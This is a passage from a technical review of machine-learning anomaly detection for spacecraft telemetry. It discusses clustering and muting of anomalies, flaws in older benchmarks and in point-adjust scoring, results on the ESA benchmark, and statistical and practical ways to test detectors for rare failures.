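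silhouette = (*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*

A silhouette score near 1 means that an event is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and a negative score means that it is closer to another one. The clusters that *k*-means found for the six events have an average score of 0.96. Grouping the events correctly by cause gives 0.09, so an engineer who chose the grouping with the better score would choose the wrong one.

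The gap statistic helps to choose the number of clusters. Adding clusters always allows a tighter fit, even in random data, so the method measures how much tighter the real data are than random data spread over the same range:

gap(*K*) = average of ln(spread in random data) − ln(spread in real data)

The spread is the total squared distance of events from the centres of their *K* clusters. Suppose that with one cluster it is 100 in both the real and the random data. With two clusters, it falls to 10 in the real data and 50 in the random data, and with three it falls to 7 and 33. The gap rises from 0 with one cluster to 1.61 with two, then falls to 1.55 with three, so two clusters are enough. Unlike the silhouette, the gap statistic can show that the data form only one cluster. Alcarria and colleagues use it each month to choose the number of operating modes. It cannot show whether a cluster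 contains one fault or two that look the same.

### Clusters found in real telemetry

Rewicki and colleagues used a year of readings, taken every five minutes, from 97 channels. In 38 temperature channels from the greenhouse's lamps, two detectors found 1,303 anomalies. Nobody had classified these by cause, so the researchers devised another way to check the clusters. Anomalies that appear in similar sensors at about the same time probably belong to one event and should be in the same cluster. The researchers' score rewards grouping such anomalies together and penalises solutions with very few clusters or many single-anomaly clusters.

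Different descriptions scored best on the substitute check and the silhouette. For anomalies in single channels grouped by *k*-means, ROCKET had the highest median on the substitute check, 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the smoothed readings. On the silhouette, ROCKET had the lowest median, 0.28, and the smoothed readings had the highest, 0.43. Rewicki and colleagues suggest that uneven cluster sizes explain the difference. They averaged the silhouette over clusters, so a few small, tight clusters could raise it even if most events were in a large, loose one.

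The researchers then looked for clusters that appeared under at least two of the four descriptions, and found ten candidate types of anomaly in the lamp temperatures. These included long peaks, nearly flat signals and unusual daytime patterns. One of the ten showed no sign of abnormal behaviour and probably consisted of false alarms. The researchers say they lack evidence of a common cause for the types that recurred.

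That study has the most detailed results, but its greenhouse was on Earth. Dijkstra tried *k*-means on detections from XMM-Newton, using measurements such as duration and the average and variance of the readings. It sometimes grouped similar anomalies, but it also sometimes split one event into two clusters because the event appeared on two channels, even when those channels normally behave almost identically. Dijkstra calls the method promising but unfinished and doesn't report how often the clusters matched engineers' classes.

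In *Unsupervised Clustering of Anomalous Samples of Time-Series Data*, Sanders, Rawal and Anand (2025) applied *k*-means to telemetry from KUbeSat-1, a small satellite from the University of Kansas. They assessed the clusters with silhouette scores and plots, which cannot show whether a cluster contains several different faults.

There is therefore little evidence that clusters match engineers' own classes. A better test would cluster the ESA anomalies without using the engineers' classes, then count the pairs of anomalies on which the clusters and classes agree, as in the six-event example.

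### Matching a new event to past cases

An anomaly can be matched to past events without clustering, as long as one of them is similar enough to be useful. *DrMUST* (Martínez Heras, Yeung and colleagues, 2009) describes a program that ESA developed with the controllers of its Venus Express spacecraft. An engineer marks an odd stretch of one channel, and the program uses DTW to search years of data for similar stretches. In one test, it searched three years of data for a four-minute pattern and found two valid matches in under two minutes.

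The program ranks the matches but doesn't decide which are real, because no single DTW distance separates good matches from bad ones in every channel. Tiny fluctuations in a quiet channel can have the same shape as a large spike, so engineers usually set a minimum size. They also have to check whether a match was just a manoeuvre or a seasonal change.

Next, the program looks for other channels involved in the anomaly. It calculates ten features for each channel, such as the average, range and slope. It reports a channel if at least one feature is similar in all the anomalous periods but different in the normal ones. This requires at least two anomalous periods and one normal period. Venus Express had about 7,000 channels, so if each had a 1% chance of being reported by coincidence, engineers would get about 70 false leads. Comparing more periods reduces that number.

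Controllers used the program to investigate friction peaks in one of the spacecraft's reaction wheels, which spin to turn the spacecraft. By matching examples from early 2009, they learned that the peaks had already occurred many times. The program found no channel that could explain the peaks, which fitted an expert's belief that the problem was inside the wheel, but it found that they made the spacecraft point less accurately.

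ESA's *DrMUST* page reports that controllers spent 20% to 30% less effort investigating anomalies, by their own estimate rather than a measured comparison.

Past cases are also recorded in written reports. *Discovery of Recurring Anomalies in Text Reports* describes NASA software for finding the same problem in reports by different people who used different words. NASA's *International Space Station (ISS) Anomalies Trending Study* aimed to make the station's anomaly history searchable for experts from outside the programme. Written reports can include information missing from the telemetry, such as what engineers found when they replaced a part.

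### Naming patterns and muting them

To name a cluster, an engineer has to compare its members with commands, operations and old reports. The German Space Operations Center already collects this information for single detections. *Three (now four) years into operations for a satellite health monitoring system* (Del Moro, Lesch and colleagues, 2025) describes a table in which engineers can label a detection as an eclipse or a manoeuvre, comment on it, link it to an anomaly report or reclassify it. The table also lists the statistical features that contributed most to each detection. Everyone can see the entries, so a second engineer doesn't need to repeat the work.

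Naming a cluster after its appearance is safer until someone has confirmed the cause. "Slow fall in coolant flow" is accurate for events 1 to 4, but "sensor drift" would be wrong for two of them.

Once engineers know that a pattern is harmless, they can mute it so that the software no longer raises an alarm when it recurs. ESA's requirements for detectors include learning from such feedback. Muting a single pattern could prevent many alarms. On one XMM-Newton temperature channel, 57 detections, more than three quarters of the total, were spikes of the same kind. They appeared just after a loss of communication that followed the spacecraft's closest pass by Earth. Dijkstra removed them from the results, although no instrument engineer had confirmed the cause.

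Muting can hide a new fault that resembles the old pattern. Suppose events 2 and 4 happened first, and engineers traced both to a drifting sensor that they could safely ignore. They then mute anything within a distance of 3 from those events. Event 1, a leak, is at a distance of 2 from both, so it raises no alarm.

Muting detections by time has a similar risk. Dijkstra first deleted every detection that overlapped an eclipse, a data gap or a limit violation, but abandoned this because it also removed large anomalies that overlapped one of these events only briefly. Setting the forecast error to zero during eclipses worked better, but it still cut off the start of one anomaly.

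Narrower muting rules reduce the danger. Engineers could mute the XMM-Newton spikes only when they occur on that channel, are no larger than usual and come just after a loss of communication at closest approach. The software can also keep counting muted events and raise an alarm if they become more frequent. For the pump, it could mute a slow fall in flow only while the coolant level stays constant, so a leak would still raise an alarm if the level sensor works.

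## How well do detectors perform on real missions?

Detectors can perform well on a few selected channels of a real mission, but they perform badly when they monitor all of them. Older results looked better because the test data were too easy and a popular scoring rule inflated the scores.

### Flaws in the older tests

For years, most researchers tested their detectors on the SMAP and Curiosity data that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory released with Telemanom. Papers call the Curiosity data MSL, short for Mars Science Laboratory, the rover's mission. Kotowski and colleagues found more than 200 documents that mention the two datasets. Together, the datasets contain 82 short records with 105 anomalies.

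In 2023, Wu and Keogh described four flaws in such data. Many of the anomalies are so trivial that a very simple rule finds them. Anomalies are also far too common. They take up 9% of the samples in SMAP and MSL, while all annotated events together take up 1.1% of the ESA data. Some labels are wrong, so a detector can lose points for a correct alarm. Anomalies also tend to come near the end of a record, so a detector that always flagged the last part would do well.

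Many researchers also wrongly treat the data as multichannel. Each record contains one channel and some commands, and the records are not synchronised with each other, so researchers cannot use them to test whether a detector can detect, for example, that a pump's flow no longer matches its speed. *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry* (Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues, 2024) adds that the commands have no meaningful correlation with the channels.

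The scoring rule, called point-adjust, dates from a 2018 paper by Xu and colleagues. If a detector flags one minute of a ten-hour anomaly, an engineer will look at the data and find the rest, but a sample-by-sample count gives the detector almost no credit. Point-adjust corrects for this by counting the whole anomaly as detected if the detector flags any sample in it.

Suppose a record has 1,000 samples, 100 of which form a single anomaly. A detector flags ten samples at random, and one falls inside the anomaly. The table gives its F1-score, which weights precision and recall equally.

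| Scoring rule | Correct | False | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sample counts | 1 sample | 9 samples | 10% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Point-adjust | 100 samples | 9 samples | 92% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Every event counts once | 1 event | 9 alarms | 10% | 100% | 0.18 |

A detector that flags each sample at random with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one hit in an anomaly of 100 samples, and a 99% chance in one of 500. Kotowski and colleagues warn that random scores can sometimes match the best published results under point-adjust.

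Hundman and colleagues counted each event once when they tested Telemanom. Counting this way removes most of the inflation, but long anomalies are still easier to detect by chance. This is one reason the ESA team limited each annotation to two weeks, according to Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2025) in *The Making of the European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection*.

### What the ESA benchmark contains

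The ESA collection has 224 channels, 821 telecommands and 1,430 annotated events, of which only 157 are anomalies. The rest are rare nominal events, communication gaps and invalid segments (data that break a mission's validity rules).

| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 14 years | 3.5 years | 8 years |
| Channels | 76 | 100 | 48 |
| Channels monitored for anomalies | 58 | 47 | 24 |
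| Telecommands | 698 | 123 | 0 |
| Anomalies | 118 | 31 | 8 |
| Rare nominal events | 78 | 613 | 25 |
| Communication gaps | 4 | 0 | 397 |
| Invalid segments | 0 | 0 | 156 |

These durations are longer than the real ones because the team multiplied each timeline by an undisclosed factor to keep the missions anonymous. Faults therefore occurred more often per real year than the table suggests. The team also hid the names and units of the channels, so a detector can't use physical knowledge, such as the higher risk of faults during solar storms.

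Operations engineers chose missions with past anomalies that are hard to detect with limit checks, which makes the test harder than average. But they included only the channels they considered essential for investigating anomalies, whereas a real spacecraft has thousands of channels. Kotowski and colleagues dropped Mission 3 from the comparison because it has many gaps and its few anomalies are trivial to detect.

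They split the data from each of the other two missions by time, training detectors on the first half and testing them on the second. This gives 84 months of test data for Mission 1 and 21 for Mission 2. Standard software often runs an unsupervised detector on all the data at once, which lets the detector use future data to set its threshold. The team changed the software to prevent this.

The team debated at length what to annotate. The anomalies missing from the engineers' reports, such as a 78-minute disturbance in seven channels of Mission 2, usually had little effect on operations. The team annotated them anyway, because a detector would otherwise be penalized for finding them. Recall on this benchmark therefore counts some anomalies that operators could safely have missed.

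### What engineers require and how the score works

The engineers and the machine-learning specialists agreed on nine requirements. In the 2026 journal version of the benchmark, three are mandatory. A detector must:

- give a clear yes or no instead of only a score
- model the dependencies between channels
- work on live data, without using later samples

It should also:

- learn from known anomalies
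- list the affected channels
- use telecommands and other supporting data
- learn from engineers' feedback
- handle irregular sampling
- run on a single powerful PC, since control rooms often keep such software separate from other systems

No method in the software library that the team searched met all nine. They chose eight methods and adapted some of them.

The benchmark ranks detectors first by how well they find events without raising false alarms, then by how well they identify the right subsystems and channels, and then by how well they avoid repeated alarms and get the timing right. Later criteria matter only when detectors tie on the earlier ones. An alarm counts as correct if it overlaps an event at any point, because any overlap is enough to start an investigation.

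The main score combines corrected precision *P*, which includes the penalty for wrongly flagged time, with recall *R*. It is a weighted harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals:

1 ÷ *F* = *w* ÷ *P* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *R*, where *w* = 1 ÷ (1 + *β*²)

A harmonic mean stays low if either number is low, so perfect recall can't make up for very poor precision. The setting *β* determines how much recall matters relative to precision. With *β* = 0.5, *w* is 0.8, and solving for *F* gives the F0.5 formula introduced earlier.

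Suppose a detector finds eight of ten events, misses two, raises two false alarms and wrongly flags 5% of nominal time:

*P* = 8 ÷ (8 + 2) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.76

*R* = 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.80

F0.5 = 1.25 × 0.76 × 0.80 ÷ (0.25 × 0.76 + 0.80) = 0.768

Without the penalty for flagged time, the score would be 0.800. The penalty is mild, given that 5% of nominal time is 72 minutes a day. The score also weights all events equally, so missing a fault that could end the mission lowers it no more than missing a harmless one.

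### From a few channels to all of them

The team tested each detector twice per mission, first on a small set of channels and then on all the monitored ones. The small sets contain six channels for Mission 1 and eleven for Mission 2. Operators commonly monitor these channels, and anomalies often affect them.

The table shows the most striking results from the 2026 journal version. Papers that quote the 2024 preprint give different figures. Each detector trained and ran on the same set of channels. Rare nominal events count as events to detect. The windowed isolation forest examines 17 consecutive samples together, and the pruned version of Telemanom discards weak detections.

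| Detector and mission | Channels | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | False alarms per month, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned Telemanom, Mission 1 | 6 | 99.9% | 42.4% | 0.786 | 0 |
| Pruned Telemanom, Mission 1 | 58 | 5.0% | 87.0% | 0.061 | 18 |
| Windowed isolation forest, Mission 2 | 11 | 95.1% | 94.0% | 0.949 | 1 |
| Windowed isolation forest, Mission 2 | 47 | 3.4% | 74.6% | 0.042 | 360 |
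| Pruned Telemanom, Mission 2 | 11 | 97.8% | 54.0% | 0.842 | fewer than 1 |
| Pruned Telemanom, Mission 2 | 47 | 5.8% | 96.4% | 0.071 | 270 |

The last column is an estimate from precision, recall and the number of test events. It is an upper limit because part of the low precision comes from the penalty for flagged time. The rates use the stretched months, so the real rates would be somewhat higher.

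On all channels, the best score was 0.061 for Mission 1 and 0.079 for Mission 2. The Mission 2 score came from a simple classifier based on principal components rather than a neural network. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that widely used detectors are not yet suitable for effective deployment, even with the team's adaptations.

Similar scores can mean very different workloads. Pruned Telemanom scored 0.061 on Mission 1 and 0.071 on Mission 2, but these results imply at most one false alarm every day or two on Mission 1 and up to nine a day on Mission 2. A control team might accept the Mission 1 rate in return for finding 87% of events, although those alarms come from only 58 channels.

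DC-VAE, the reconstructor, did badly on the main score, F0.5, but better on timing. An alarm at the exact start of an event gets full marks for timing, and marks fall quickly for early alarms and slowly for moderately late ones. With a threshold of three standard deviations on the six channels of Mission 1, DC-VAE scored 0.90 for timing and only 0.003 on F0.5. Telemanom without pruning scored 0.43 for timing. Kotowski and colleagues suggest that a better threshold procedure would considerably improve DC-VAE's F0.5.

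Comparisons within the ESA results are mostly fair because the team tested all the detectors on the same data and scored them the same way. The team mainly used default settings, so the results reflect performance with little tuning. The weighting *β* matters on the small set for Mission 2, where pruned Telemanom beats the windowed isolation forest only if *β* falls to 0.1, which makes recall almost irrelevant. On Mission 1, pruned Telemanom ranks first for every *β* the team tried.

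### Why more channels make detection harder

More channels give more chances for a false alarm. If each of *N* channels has a probability *p* of a false alarm on a given day, and the channels are independent, then:

probability of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at 1%, the probability is 6% for six channels, 44% for 58 and almost 100% for 1,000.

Going from 11 to 47 channels can't fully explain the increase in false alarms. It creates about four times as many chances for one, but the windowed isolation forest's false alarms may have risen several hundredfold. When Kotowski and colleagues counted false alarms for random selections of channels, the total grew roughly logarithmically with the number of channels, so each added channel contributed fewer new ones.

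Training on many channels also makes a detector worse at finding anomalies in a few of them, as Telemanom's loss of precision on Mission 1 showed. With pruning, its F0.5-score on the six channels fell from 0.786 when it was trained on those six alone to 0.054 when it was trained on all 58. This comparison is fairer than the one in the table because the test events are the same. On Mission 2, the score fell from 0.842 to 0.312.

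Recall on the six channels of Mission 1 rose at the same time from 42% to 85%, possibly because the pruned version ignores forecast errors below a fixed level that the team chose by hand. If a network forecasts less accurately when it handles 58 channels, more of its errors exceed that level, and it flags more real events along with much more noise.

In distance-based methods, small fluctuations across many channels add up, so a normal moment can end up almost as far from past data as an abnormal one. False detections also spread between channels that share a model.

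### Planned events that look like faults

Rare nominal events make some of these scores misleadingly high and others misleadingly low. Most of the tested methods can't distinguish these events from anomalies, so the main results count detections of either as correct. Kotowski and colleagues also report results for anomalies alone.

On the six channels of Mission 1, pruned Telemanom found 25 of the 29 anomalies but only about three of the 36 rare nominal events. Its score for anomalies alone is 0.968. Its recall of 42% in the main results is therefore low mostly because it did not flag planned events, which operators do not want flagged.

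On Mission 2, by contrast, the windowed isolation forest scored 0.949 on the small set but found none of the four real anomalies. Its score came entirely from the 345 rare nominal events in the test data, which mostly involve large, sudden changes. Pruned Telemanom also missed all four anomalies. Kotowski and colleagues note that Mission 2 has no clear periodic pattern and many commanded events that a forecaster cannot predict.

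The full test for Mission 2 contains nine anomalies among 352 rare nominal events, and no detector accurately identified all nine. Telemanom's reported recall was 100%, with or without pruning, but its precision was 0.1%, which means up to about a thousand alarms for each real anomaly. The recall figures for this test are uncertain because some, such as 50%, are impossible with nine anomalies.

In several event classes on Mission 1, only the telecommands distinguish a rare nominal event from an anomaly. The isolation forests and the other unsupervised methods in the benchmark received no telecommands, so they could not distinguish the two.

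### How much history a detector needs

A new spacecraft has little past data, so the team repeated the test on the small sets with shorter training periods and the same test data.

| Training data, Mission 1 | Pruned Telemanom's F0.5 |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.227 |
| 10 months | 0.311 |
| 21 months | 0.776 |
| 42 months | 0.776 |
| 84 months | 0.786 |

On Mission 2, the windowed isolation forest's score rose from 0.020 with one month of training data to 0.901 with five. Kotowski and colleagues estimate a reasonable minimum of 21 months for Mission 1 and five for Mission 2. Some other detectors did not perform best with the longest training period, possibly because the spacecraft's behaviour had changed during that period.

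A detector that needs 21 months of data would miss most of a three-year round trip to Mars. Engineers could instead train it on data from a similar vehicle, but differences between the vehicles may cause false alarms, as they did with the Ares I-X rocket.

### Higher scores on the same data

Several later results on the ESA data are much higher, but few are directly comparable. Alcarria and colleagues, whose monthly retraining gave 0.700 and 0.698, started testing in the second month of each mission. Their Mission 1 test therefore includes the first year, when events were most frequent, while the ESA team used that year only for training. They also cite an industrial unsupervised detector that scored 0.424 on Mission 1 and 0.882 on Mission 2 with a fixed split. Goetze and colleagues, who shrank detectors for small satellites, added a tolerance for early alarms, so they counted some alarms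 as correct that the ESA team would count as false.

In 2025, ESA ran a public competition on the Kaggle website with a separate, hidden test set from Mission 1. It used the benchmark's main score and counted rare nominal events as anomalies. Allegrini and Pompei (2026), in *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry*, describe an entry that learned from labelled events:

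1. The program cuts each channel into stretches of equal length and calculates statistics such as the average, variance and slope.
2. It compares each stretch with short patterns taken from labelled anomalies, called shapelets.
3. It keeps the highest and lowest value of each measurement over several neighbouring stretches. This suits the competition's score, because one strong signal during an event is enough.
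4. Several classifiers estimate the probability of an anomaly in each channel, and a second layer of models combines their estimates.
5. A third layer combines the results from different channels.

The second layer trains on data that the first layer has not used, so it learns how reliable the first layer's estimates are on new data, where they are usually worse.

The entry ranked first on the public part of the test, with a score of 0.931, and third on the private part, with 0.853. Competitors see their public scores while they work, so the drop may partly reflect choices that happened to suit the public part.

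The private score is far above the 0.061 that pruned Telemanom reached on all channels of the same mission. But Allegrini and Pompei had labelled examples, designed their program for Mission 1 and were tested on different data. The gap suggests that years of labelled history and careful design can help a great deal. We cannot tell from it how an unsupervised detector would perform, or how many of the entry's correct alarms were about planned manoeuvres.

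*Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared three neural networks that learn from labels with two unsupervised methods. On the full set of Mission 1 channels, the best F0.5-score was 0.781, from a graph attention network, which learns how much each channel should influence the interpretation of related ones. On the full set of Mission 2 channels, the best was only 0.279, from a network that uses convolutions of several lengths.

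These scores can't be compared with ESA's because the formula leaves out the penalty for flagged time. The paper also contains errors that make its results hard to trust. One network has identical results in all five columns for two missions. On the small set for Mission 1, the graph attention network has a recall of 1.2% and an "event-based accuracy" of 90%. The paper defines that accuracy as correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, false alarms and misses, so it can't exceed recall. The 90% looks like the share of individual samples that the network classified correctly, and its precision and recall may also be calculated from samples.

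### Individual segments from OPS-SAT

OPS-SAT was a small ESA satellite that tested new software in orbit from December 2019 to May 2024. Ruszczak and colleagues published 2,123 short segments of its telemetry from three magnetometer channels and six light-sensor channels. Engineers chose these segments because they found them the most interesting, and labelled 434 of them (20%) as anomalous.

The task is to decide whether each segment as a whole is anomalous. Ruszczak and colleagues described every segment with 18 numbers, such as its average, length and number of peaks. They trained 30 methods on 1,594 segments and tested them on another 529.

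| Method | Learns from labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | Yes | 96.3% | 92.9% | 0.946 |
| MO-GAAL | No | 98.5% | 57.5% | 0.726 |
| Isolation forest | No | 29.7% | 29.2% | 0.295 |

MO-GAAL, the best unsupervised method, generates artificial outliers and trains a network to separate them from the data. It found 65 of the 113 anomalous segments and raised one false alarm. The isolation forest did only a little better than flagging a random fifth of the segments, which would give an F1-score of about 0.21.

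The methods in this test can be compared fairly with each other because they all used the same segments and features, but their results cannot be compared fairly with those from the ESA benchmark. The telemetry was already cut into segments, and no method had to combine several channels. The researchers also split the segments at random instead of by time, so a detector could train on segments recorded after the ones it was tested on. They set the methods' expected share of anomalies to 20%, but operators would not know this share in advance.

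The high share of anomalies also raises precision. The neural network wrongly flagged four of the 416 nominal segments, or about 1%. If only one segment in 1,000 were anomalous and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would be:

0.001 × 0.929 ÷ (0.001 × 0.929 + 0.999 × 0.0096) = 8.8%

About ten of every eleven alarms would then be false, although the same network had a precision of 96.3% in the test.

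## How can a detector be tested for failures that have hardly ever happened?

Rare failures have happened too few times to prove that a detector will find them. Engineers can get more evidence by hiding known failures from the detector, inserting artificial ones into real data, causing faults on a test bench, using cases from similar spacecraft and running the detector on live data. A detector can pass any of these tests and still miss the next real failure.

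### What a perfect record proves

Suppose a detector finds all nine faults in a test. If its true recall is *r* and the cases are independent, the probability of nine detections in a row is *r*⁹. A detector with a recall of 90% would get a perfect result 39% of the time, and one with a recall of 72% would still get one about 5% of the time. Statisticians usually reject only values that would make the result less likely than 5%. For *n* detections out of *n*, the lowest recall they cannot reject is:

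*r*ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is a one-sided 95% confidence bound. If the detector missed some cases, the calculation adds up the probabilities of the actual result and all better results.

| Detected | Recall in the test | Lowest recall the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 47% |
| 8 of 9 | 89% | 57% |
| 9 of 9 | 100% | 72% |
| 25 of 29 | 86% | 71% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 90% |
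| 59 of 59 | 100% | 95% |

The ESA test on all Mission 2 channels has nine anomalies, and pruned Telemanom scored 25 out of 29 on six channels of Mission 1. Quality Digest rearranges the formula to give the number of cases a test needs: *n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*), where *C* is the confidence and *R* the required success rate. Showing a recall of 99% with 95% confidence takes 299 detections without a miss, nearly twice the number of anomalies in the whole ESA collection.

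The same reasoning applies to false alarms. If *p* is the probability of a false alarm on any given day, the probability of *n* silent days is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, sets this to 0.05 and takes logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is at most about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who report no complications, provided they have more than 30 cases. After a year without false alarms, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 0.8% a day, which still allows about three days with false alarms in the next year.

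Both bounds require independent cases with a constant probability, a condition that O’Reilly's *Case Summary* states for the rule of three. Telemetry often violates this condition. If the nine detections came from three faults that each recurred twice, the evidence is closer to three out of three, which lowers the bound on recall to 37%. Thirty quiet days of cruise can't be used to bound the false-alarm rate during a week of manoeuvres. The bounds are also invalid if someone tuned the detector on the same cases.

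Engineers may know something about a failure before it has ever happened, for example from testing the part. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for including such knowledge as a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the data came in. Priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates from the same data. After 30 days without a false alarm, one common choice gives an expected false-alarm rate of 3.1% a day and another 1.6%.

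Winkler and colleagues also warn that a deliberately cautious bound can lead to a harmful decision later. Suppose a type of rocket failure has not occurred in 100 launches, so its probability could be as high as 3%. If engineers use 3% as the actual rate, the hypothetical abort trigger from earlier appears to save more than 400 crews for each one it kills. At the other rate used earlier, one in a million, it kills far more crews than it saves.

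### Hiding a whole class of failure

If coolant leaks occur in both the training and the test data, a good score shows only that the software can recognise more leaks. To find out how it handles an unfamiliar failure, engineers can remove every leak from the training data and then test on leaks. *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (2022), a paper on detectors that learn from a few labelled anomalies, takes this approach in its "hard setting", where the training anomalies all come from one class and the test anomalies come only from the others.

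*Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2021) repeats this test with each class in turn as the source of examples. It leaves out some classes with only one to five samples because they are too small to train on. Many types of spacecraft failure would be left out for the same reason.

*Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data* (2020) gives an encouraging result for aircraft sensors. On simulated lift measurements, a detector trained only on sudden sensor failures had a recall of 94.8%. One trained only on slow drift had a recall of 98.7%, compared with 96.4% for one trained on all the fault types. But these were all faults in the same sensor, and they probably disturb its readings in related ways, so a detector that generalises from drift to noise may still miss a different kind of failure, such as a leak.

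Although an unsupervised detector doesn't train on labelled failures, people may adjust its settings after looking at past anomalies. For example, Kotowski and colleagues chose pruned Telemanom's minimum error by examining errors in the validation data, which included anomalies. A test that hides a class of failure from the detector should therefore also remove that class from the data people use to choose settings.

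### Learning from one or a few examples

ESA's *Few-Shot Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024) describes a supervised study in which the Polish company KP Labs sought a detector that could learn from a single example of each failure. The detector had to perform significantly better on known classes than the same method without the examples, and at least as well on new classes. The team rearranged the training data by class and tried four methods.

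| Method | Data | Better on known classes | No worse on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSAD | OPS-SAT | No | Yes |
| DevNet | OPS-SAT | Yes | Yes |
| DC-VAE with an added training penalty | Simulated | Partly | No |
| Memory modules | Simulated | Yes, in a first trial | Yes, in a first trial |

DevNet, which *Deep Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2019) introduced, trains directly on the anomaly score. It expresses each score as a number of standard deviations *d* from the average of a reference bell curve:

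penalty for a nominal example = |*d*|

penalty for an anomaly = 5 − *d*, or zero if *d* is above 5

Training keeps the scores of nominal data near the average and pushes the scores of known anomalies at least five standard deviations above it. In the 2019 tests, the network learned from 30 labelled anomalies per dataset and ranked anomalies much better than an isolation forest did.

The ESA study found a clear benefit from DevNet even with very few examples, but DevNet used hand-made features from hand-picked OPS-SAT segments, not continuous telemetry. The memory modules looked promising, but the team ran out of time to build them into DC-VAE. None of the four methods fully met the goal of learning from a single manoeuvre or eclipse not to flag the next one.

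KP Labs rated the work at technology readiness level 3 out of 9 and planned to continue with memory modules in a project on detectors that keep learning in orbit. Later supervised work on ESA data, by Allegrini and Pompei and by Nguyen and colleagues, used years of labelled events instead of a handful.

### Training only on the past

Engineers can also pick a date before a known failure, train the detector on data from before that date, freeze all its settings and run it on the data that followed. This shows whether the detector would have caught the failure at the time, and it includes the effects of ageing and changing operations. Early in a mission, almost every failure is new. In the six-channel set for Mission 1, for example, the first three months contain one anomaly and the later test period contains 29.

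Hindsight can weaken such a test even if the software uses no future data, as in Iverson's analysis of Columbia's last launch. A team may also try many settings on the same old failure and report the one that worked. If 20 useless settings each have an independent 10% chance of flagging the failure by luck, the chance that at least one does is 88%.

### Injecting artificial faults into real data

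Engineers can create as many test cases as they want, with real noise and known start times, by injecting artificial faults into normal telemetry. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, used data from four reaction wheels on an ESA Earth observation satellite. They trained an autoencoder on normal windows of 16 samples from 16 channels. Then they corrupted other normal windows in five ways: random noise, a constant offset, a single spike, a step, and a mathematical rotation that changed the signal's frequencies.

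A randomly chosen corrupted window almost always has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. The rate was lowest, at 97%, for an offset in the channels of a single wheel.

This result probably overstates how well the detector would find real faults. Capelli and colleagues consider the test challenging, but each disturbance had as much energy as the signal, whereas a worn bearing may start with a much fainter change. Extra friction would also affect a wheel's motor current, speed and temperature in different ways and at different times, but the team applied the same type of disturbance to every affected channel. Simple disturbances may have been enough for their main purpose, explaining detections.

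Injecting many faults can create false confidence. Detecting 1,000 out of 1,000 offsets supports a recall of at least 99.7%, but only for offsets of that kind and size. It is more useful to vary the size and report the smallest fault the detector reliably finds. Someone other than the designer should choose the faults, because designers tend to inject the ones they had in mind when they built the detector.

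Engineers can also make a test fault from real data. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020), researchers took force-plate data from a person with an uneven walk and replaced one step of the right foot with one of the weaker left foot. Nine out of ten volunteers could find the change by careful inspection. For the invented coolant pump, engineers could keep a speed of 5,000 rpm and paste in the flow recorded at 3,400 rpm. Each reading would be genuine, but the combination would be wrong. This method can't produce readings that the spacecraft has never recorded.

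### Faults on test benches and in simulators

A hardware testbed shows how a fault spreads through real equipment. *Benchmarking Diagnostic Algorithms on an Electrical Power System Testbed* (Kurtoglu, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2009) compared ten programs on a NASA power system with batteries, relays, pumps and fans. The team caused faults by tripping circuit breakers, blocking commands and altering sensor readings. Most of the programs used engineers' models of the system instead of learning normal behaviour from data.

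The simpler version of the test had 30 healthy runs and 32 runs with a fault, each about four minutes long. Many of the missed faults were sensors stuck at a value within their normal range. When one voltage sensor froze this way, only the program ProADAPT detected it. A frozen reading lacks the usual small fluctuations, but limit checks don't measure those. In a healthy run, a single spike in a current sensor triggered false alarms from seven of the nine programs in this version.

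Two programs had no false alarms but missed about half of the faults. Thirty runs without a false alarm are still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 9.5% per run, which could mean 34 false alarms a day at four minutes per run.

Kurtoglu and colleagues included only sudden faults that lasted until the end of the run, and they installed no broken parts. A later competition on the same testbed included intermittent faults, defined by how long they last on average and how long the part works normally in between (PHM Society, 2010).

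Engineers can use simulators to produce faults that would be too dangerous or expensive to cause in hardware, and to try out remedies. *Convolutional Neural Network Design and Evaluation* (2024) used an Airbus simulator to inject faults into motion sensors at random times, and limited how long each fault lasted so that many would fit into the simulations. This gives a network many examples to learn from, but precision measured on such data would be far higher than on a spacecraft with a few anomalies a year.

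A simulator contains only the physics its designers put in. One that left out gas bubbles could not have produced the fault that developed in the station's cooling loop in January 2007. If the same people design the simulator and the detector, they may leave the same failure out of both. Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025), in *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, began with a simulated rocket engine valve and planned to move on to a test bench where electric motors operate real valves. They say the system needs tests with real data before it is used in operation.

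### Borrowing cases from sister spacecraft

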